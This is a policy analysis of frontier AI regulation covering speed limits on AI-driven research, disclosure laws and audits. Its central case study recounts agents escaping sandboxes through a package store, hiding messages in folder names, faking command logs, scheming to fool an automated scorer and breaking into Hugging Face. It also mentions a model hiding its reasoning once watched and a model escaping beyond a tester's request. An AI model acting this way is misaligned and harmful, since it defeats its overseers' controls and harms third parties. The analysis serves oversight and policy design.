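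The text gives the Energy Secretary slightly more power than this criticism implies, because anyone who produces or owns a covered model must hand over material on request, whether or not the model has been released. The Secretary could therefore ask about an unreleased model, but would first have to know that it existed.

The SAFE draft moves the test earlier, to before internal deployment, which is a large improvement for takeover risk. But evaluators can't test a model without running it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a test, so a rule that required approval only before internal deployment might not have stopped them. A law could allow developers to run an unapproved model only for training and testing, on machines that inspectors had already checked and that had no route to the internet. Officials would approve the test site before anyone knew what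 the model could do, much as nuclear regulators approve a reactor's design before operators load the fuel.

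## Limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research

Developers now use their newest models to write code and run experiments for later models. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. Checking each model before a company uses it does not limit how soon the next one arrives, but some recent proposals would limit the speed of this research.

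### Why speed matters to takeover risk

Suppose evaluators need ten weeks to examine a model properly. They have time to spare if the company finishes a new model every six months, but if it finishes one every six weeks, it will replace each model before they have finished examining it. Tests are also becoming less informative. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it.

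People may also stop understanding the work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If one model designs its successor's training and another reviews the design, a change that makes the successor less honest could go unnoticed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Such self-improvement could also widen the lead of plotters with exclusive access to the best models.

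### How much AI has sped up AI research

The danger depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough that the next one takes less time than the last, even without more chips or staff. Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days. Ten improvements take about 450 days if each takes 20% less time than the one before, but about 1,600 days if each takes 10% longer because the easy ideas run out.

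In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. In a paper that month, METR's Tom Cunningham and his coauthors also found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining.

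METR published a more worrying result on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for wider uncertainty, METR put the figure at 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On the central estimates, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still less than double.

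The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

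In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even a true 12-fold gain could produce only a modest overall speed-up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes only the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

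Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In weak recursion, a technology helps make more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball sees plenty of evidence for the weak kind at Anthropic and almost none for the strong kind. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but says companies have also greatly expanded the computing they use to run models for research.

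A law that applied only to AI that can do all AI research could come too late. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

### Growth bounds and waiting periods

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first bill to address the problem directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on the inputs to development or on "the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

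A company can plan ahead to stay within a limit on inputs, such as the computing it uses for research. But AI that finds better methods gets more out of the same computing, which is the effect the limit is meant to contain. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but a company cannot tell whether it has exceeded the limit until it has trained the model, so CAISI would need a rule for models that turn out more capable than expected. It could, for example, keep them out of research until the limit rises to their level.

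In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit unchecked progress, and said that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

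Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a legal waiting period. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a frontier model with significantly higher abilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and that a qualified agency could extend this considerably. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

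He would combine the wait with the same outline's capability limits, which he prefers to caps on computation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency such as CAISI would set these limits, but that the essay suggests no values for them.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, "People must remain in control of the future", by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits, which could change as safety techniques improve, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI favours defining the thresholds with a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT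 Turns 4* (2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that is better at predicting text has a lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so a company could stop a run just before it crossed a threshold. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so a regulator would have to standardise both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems without lowering its perplexity.

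### What a waiting period would do

A company that takes 60 days to build each new model with the previous one's help completes about six generations in a year. If the law requires a 60-day wait after each model, and work on the next one stops during the wait, each generation takes 120 days and the company completes about three. With a 90-day wait, it completes about 2.4.

A 60-day cycle is plausible. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February, that noticeably better models might arrive every one to two months even if automated research had a fairly modest effect.

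But people and older models could keep working during the wait. If they work half as fast as they would with the new model, then in a 60-day wait they finish work that would take 30 days with it. The rest takes another 30 days with the new model's help, so the whole cycle takes 90 days.

| Waiting period | Generations a year if work stops | Generations a year if work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
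| None | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Larger steps could cancel the slowdown. Six generations that each improve some measure by 10% raise it by 77% (1.1^6 ≈ 1.77), and so do three generations that each improve it by 21% (1.21^3 ≈ 1.77). At 2.4 generations a year, each would have to improve it by about 27%. A company that must wait 60 days after any significant advance, however large, has a reason to make each one larger. Larger steps are also more dangerous, since people get fewer chances to notice a problem before it becomes serious.

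A company could also avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it isn't obvious whether these were four generations or one. If the law applied only to models at least 10% better than their immediate predecessor, a company could make three successive gains of 5%, or almost 16% in total, without waiting. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

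A growth bound could deal with both problems by making the delay proportional to the gain. If the law allowed 20 points a year on an agreed index, a model 5 points better than the last would have to wait three months before it could help with research, and one 10 points better would have to wait six. The agency could do something similar by lengthening Amodei's waiting period for unusually large advances.

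### What an inspector would measure

According to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants companies to report how much of the research process they have automated. No single figure would be enough, because each can mislead.

| Measure | What an inspector would examine | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for research | Records of which models and experiments ran | Better methods achieve more with the same computing |
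| Share of work done by AI | Project records and a sample of tasks | The result depends on what counts as a task and as leading it |
| Human sign-offs | Approval logs and interviews | People may approve work they don't understand |
| Benchmark gains | Scores of all models, including unreleased ones | Tests favour well-defined tasks, and models may underperform |

Sign-offs are the easiest evidence of oversight to fake without technically lying. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, on average. An inspector could ask the engineer to explain a random sample, or plant some flawed changes and count how many the engineer catches. Either would be a much better test of "meaningful" oversight than a signature.

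Benchmark results have to include unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

A waiting period is easier to check than the quality of oversight, but checking it requires access inside the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it follows its 14-day rule, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. A law could require the company to block a new model's access to its research systems during the waiting period, and let an inspector check the access records. The exemption for safety research would be harder to police, because methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

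Inspectors would also have little time. METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 78 days, longer than Amodei's shortest waiting period. It concerned the company's overall speed, not whether a particular model was safe. An agency that started from scratch with each model would probably need an extension every time.

### The dispute over slowing down

People who want a ban consider a speed limit too weak. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by renewing his call for a ban. Bernie Sanders, explaining the bill he and Casar introduced in September, said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake and not merely slow down. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since even a 90-day wait would allow more than three generations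 a year if older models did much of the work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only make risky development look safe.

Supporters can reply that the agency could extend the wait until it had better evidence. If it did this whenever a test was inconclusive, the speed limit would come close to banning the most automated research. The agency would have to be willing to withhold approval for months under pressure from some of the world's richest companies.

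The companies also might not support such a law in practice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is its October draft, which contained little of what Amodei's essay describes. CNA reported that the draft would even have barred agencies from suspending a model's development or internal use on their own authority.

Opponents of any slowdown fear losing the benefits of AI progress. Ball accepts laws to keep people in control of AI development, but he opposes banning the use of AI in research because the same progress could produce new medicines and materials. Developers also rely on AI to monitor their agents and find security flaws. Amodei's exemption for safety work partly addresses this. His waiting period would restrict research on new models, but companies could keep selling existing ones. Customers would still get later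 models more slowly.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulator itself trustworthy. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. A uniform waiting period with published exceptions would give officials less room for favouritism than open-ended power to decide how fast each company may go, but it couldn't adapt as well to unusual models.

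In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress take a position between these camps. They recommend starting now to prepare the means to slow down, and choosing measures that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support developing such tools.

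Foreign competition worries both politicians and companies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump, who treats AI as a race with one winner, rejected Amodei's September proposal, and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and a law halved the American rate, China would close a lead of that size in one to two years, or in 18 months to three years if the law cut the rate by only a third.

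Amodei would protect the American lead over China by tightening controls on chip exports and limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. If these measures slowed China as well, the lead would last longer. Without them, an American speed limit would give researchers a limited time to work on safety, and the government would have to decide before the lead ran out whether to extend the limit, drop it or seek an agreement with China.

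## Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

A government can't enforce a ban or a waiting period if it doesn't know what a company is building. Disclosure laws try to provide that information without telling companies what they may build. They require a developer to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. If the company ignores its plan, the plan becomes evidence against it, and the law protects some of the employees who report the breach.

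### How a disclosure law works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write its own safety plan, or safety framework, covering ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its overseers.

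SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, including promises the law didn't require it to make. Suppose the framework promises that engineers will stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. If they let such a test continue, the company has broken the law. If the company then says publicly that it kept its promise, it may break the law again, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and in good faith.

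A company can also change its promises under SB 53. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years.

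New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds yearly independent audits. In the EU, the AI Act sets out general duties, and the Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to meet them. OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. Signatories send their full documents to the European Commission's AI Office but publish much less.

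| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports | August 2025 |
| What companies publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
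| Loss of control as a named risk | Yes, if it could contribute to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California | Yes, one of four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Internal deployment | In the framework, with regular confidential summaries to the state | Confidential quarterly summaries to the state | In the framework, with regular summaries to the state | The Code covers a model's whole life, but the Act may not cover a model that never reaches the market |
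| What counts as an incident | Injury or death from loss of control or from access to weights, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | As in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

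### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these definitions work in practice. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came out the same day.

During training, OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that control what a program can reach. Many agents could get software only from an internal package store called Artifactory. The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent needed online files it couldn't open for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message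 board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Responders then discovered how far the agents had got and took the system offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

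By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. They also built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the software they had to break into couldn't be exploited in the way the test specified. They soon worked out how to forge the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got them. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and some guessed that Hugging Face held useful information about it.

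On 10 July, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. About 700 agents joined the attack. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the company's server workers, entered its private network and copied four private code repositories.

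Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's network prompted a new investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

Both reports leave gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onwards. OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded its response to the earlier warnings. It could also remove non-public information from METR's text. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but METR did not check this claim.

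### Whether the law required a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, and a catastrophe counts only once it has caused harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no account of it suggests damage close to $1 billion.

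The remaining kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is required. The law exempts such deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exemption arguably doesn't apply to ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, because it was designed to bring out hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test, but the law's text is narrower than that.

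It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These false records were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The state could argue that an agent that fakes its logs defeats monitoring whatever its motive. OpenAI could reply that the fakes were easy to spot and didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely.

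New York and Illinois will probably face the same argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same test exemption from New York's amended law, and Illinois closely follows both states' definitions. An earlier version of New York's law would have fitted the case better. National Law Review's list of incidents from that version includes a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which fairly describes what happened to Artifactory.

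The EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, even if no one is injured, and doesn't exempt tests. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The main doubt is whether the AI Act applies to the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, and METR and Redwood attributed roughly 5% of the activity to it. Its involvement gives the Commission a stronger argument that the Act applies, although the tested copies ran without the usual safeguards.

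The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing would exclude the break-in altogether. Testers provoke dangerous behaviour deliberately, and without the exemption they would have to report every successful test. But the exemption could be limited to the test environment. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. A well-drafted law could exempt the escape the researcher asked for and still require a report on anything the model did beyond that.

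SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents in 2026. Mission Local reports that systems from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Most of these incidents are known to outsiders because a company chose to disclose them or gave investigators access, so the number of other incidents is unknown.

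### What a deadline would have changed

A deadline would have made little difference to the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public a day later, well within 72 hours. Earlier reports on the warning signs could have mattered more. The table shows when those reports would have been due if the law had treated each warning as an incident and the deadline had run from the day staff noticed it.

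| Warning | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Alarm during ExploitGym, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Takeover of Artifactory, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The state would have heard about all three warnings before then under a 72-hour rule, but only the May report would have been due under a 15-day rule. Even a prompt report would have helped only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to act, because SB 53 doesn't give the emergency office power to stop a test.

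The starting point of each deadline also matters. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk. New York's wording makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. Under either law, a company like OpenAI could still argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until its leaders understood what its engineers already knew.

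In another case, the government concerned waited much longer to be told. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

OpenAI learned of the access in August and disclosed it on 10 September, so it waited between 10 and 40 days. A 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 September at the latest, and the EU Code's five-day deadline by 5 September. California's 15-day deadline would have required an earlier report only if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. None of these deadlines would have led OpenAI to discover the June access any sooner.

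These calculations assume that the access counted as an incident. Under the three state laws it probably didn't, unless it injured somebody or involved the kind of deception they describe. The Kill Switch Act's 15 days would not have applied if the agents were in structured testing. More importantly, a report under any of these laws would have gone to American or EU officials, not to Australia. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. A law meant to contain escaped agents should also require the developer to warn whoever owns the systems they have entered, since the owner can immediately change passwords and disconnect machines.

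### Proposals to widen the definition

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Companies would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the June takeover of Artifactory, which was a clearer warning than anything that reached the state but happened on OpenAI's own network.

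Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies on 18 September to recommend changes by 16 November. He asked them how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That phrase could include events inside a company. But if every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox counted, a company running tens of thousands of agents might send the state more reports than anyone could read. Legislators could instead require an individual report when an agent gets past a security boundary or tampers with its logs, and a monthly count of failed attempts.

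### Who may speak, and to whom

Incident reports depend on managers recognising a problem and admitting it. Whistleblower law gives the state another source of information, such as an engineer at an AI company who sees an alarm like the one on 27 June, believes the test should stop, and is overruled.

SB 53 gives its special protection only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer on call probably qualifies. A researcher who comes across the agents' messages while working on something else may not, and an outside contractor doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the companies had sought.

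The engineer may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Fear that agents will hack another company may not be enough, since the expected harm must reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The engineer's position is much stronger if the company's framework promised to stop such a test, because ignoring the alarm would then be a violation. A vague framework makes a violation harder to establish, for whistleblowers as well as prosecutors.

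Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees who use it receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's directors see the reports at least quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

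Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no one threatens to fire them. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then released former staff from these terms. SB 53 prohibits contracts and policies that stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Federal trade-secret law also lets people confidentially give secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation, but it doesn't help when the dangerous conduct is legal.

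These laws don't give employees a general right to warn the public. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". SB 53 doesn't protect statements like that in the press.

California's general whistleblower statute covers employees outside safety teams, but only if they report a breach of law. Illinois protects whistleblowers and has stronger duties on internal reporting than California or New York. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law. EU rules protect a wider group, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. They also cover disclosure to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

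The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies of any size. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to reach California's threshold for a catastrophe, so the engineer in the example would have a better claim.

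The bill, which Congress has not passed, would protect disclosures to regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. No employment or arbitration agreement could waive these rights. The bill would be especially useful against a takeover by people, because an employee who discovered a hidden loyalty in a model could take the evidence to members of Congress from either party.

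### Compliance and the company's own standard

Outsiders have little evidence on whether companies obey these laws. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for AI, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

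Part of the difficulty is that California exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from its public records law. There are good reasons for this, since a report may describe a flaw that attackers could use. But when there is no news of incidents, the public can't tell whether none happened, companies didn't report them, or the state is withholding the reports. California's yearly anonymised reports on incidents, which begin in January 2027 according to O'Melveny, should help a little, but they won't contain much if hardly any events meet the definition of an incident.

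The deeper criticism is that companies set their own standards. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A promise to shut down an escaped agent within an hour is much easier to break than a promise to "respond appropriately", so the law gives careful companies a reason to commit to less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

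Supporters reply that regulators don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

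This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state getting the right information. In the Hugging Face case it didn't, because the definition left out the near-misses that would have taught officials the most. Legislators can correct the definition without deciding how companies should build AI. A better definition wouldn't solve the problem of verification, though, because a company won't report an incident it misses or hides. Of the three states, only Illinois has so far required a routine outside check.

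## Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, are one of several plans to have outsiders check what AI developers say about themselves. Others appear in bills in Congress, a White House accord and the companies' own pledges. The plans differ in who does the checking, who pays and how much of the company the examiners may see.

### Three designs

In a periodic audit, a private firm visits once or twice a year, compares the company's conduct with its promises and writes a report. An independent verification organisation is also private, but it needs a government licence and monitors the company continuously. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and may come from a non-profit or the government.

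| Design | Where it appears | Who pays | What the examiners may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic private audit | Illinois law, FRONTIER Act for large developers, White House accord | The company | Under the FRONTIER Act, whatever the audit reasonably needs, though the company may forbid copying |
| Licensed verification organisation | FRONTIER Act for the largest developers, MONITOR Act | Under the FRONTIER Act, the company that hires it | Under the FRONTIER Act, unredacted records, staff and systems, including internal use of models |
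| Private embedded evaluator | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the agreement | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Government embedded evaluator | SAFE AI Act draft | Presumably taxpayers | Models before internal use and before release |

The depth of an examination matters as much as its type. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four assurance levels, which describe how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and accept much of the company's information without checking it. At AAL-2, they have more time and deeper access to non-public information. At AAL-4, outsiders check continuously and could catch even a company trying hard to deceive them. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers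 and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels require methods that researchers have yet to develop.

A fairly shallow audit may be enough to find that an overconfident company has misjudged its agents, because the company will probably hand over the records that show its mistake. But a chief executive who has trained a hidden loyalty into a model may also control the records, so only an audit built to withstand deception would have much chance of finding the loyalty. Audits may also need to become deeper over time. AVERI's Nat Purser told AP that as models become more powerful, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them".

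### An audit from scope to publication

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that staff will stop any internal agent within an hour if it reaches the internet without permission. The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's scope, meaning which models and months it covers. If it covers only released models, the auditor won't examine the internal agents for which the company is most likely to break its promise.

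The auditor then needs access to the alarm records, the agents' raw logs, the training records and the people who were on call. An agent may have escaped without setting off an alarm, so the auditor should search a sample of the raw logs for escapes. The training records can show whether the company trained the model to avoid whatever sets off the alarm. If it did, a fall in the number of alarms may only mean that the model has learned to hide. The auditor should interview staff without their managers present, since an engineer may not want to admit in front of them that somebody overruled her.

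For example, an auditor might find 40 escapes, 34 of which staff stopped within the hour. In the other six cases, staff decided that the test could safely continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor would report six breaches and recommend an automatic shutdown. After the company installed one, the auditor would check it by staging a harmless escape at three in the morning. The company would then publish the report without the details an attacker could use.

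So far, the auditor has only checked whether the company kept its promise. A company could pass this audit and still be unsafe, because an agent can steal a password and copy itself elsewhere in much less than an hour. Somebody also has to judge whether the promise is good enough.

### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require both kinds of check. Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a licence. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but it could make the auditor work on its premises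 and could forbid note-taking.

The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, including for models they use only internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings before officials saw them. OpenAI and Anthropic could both do this with METR's reports on them this year. The organisation would also have to describe any important limit on its access, so a company's refusal to show it something important would be recorded in the report.

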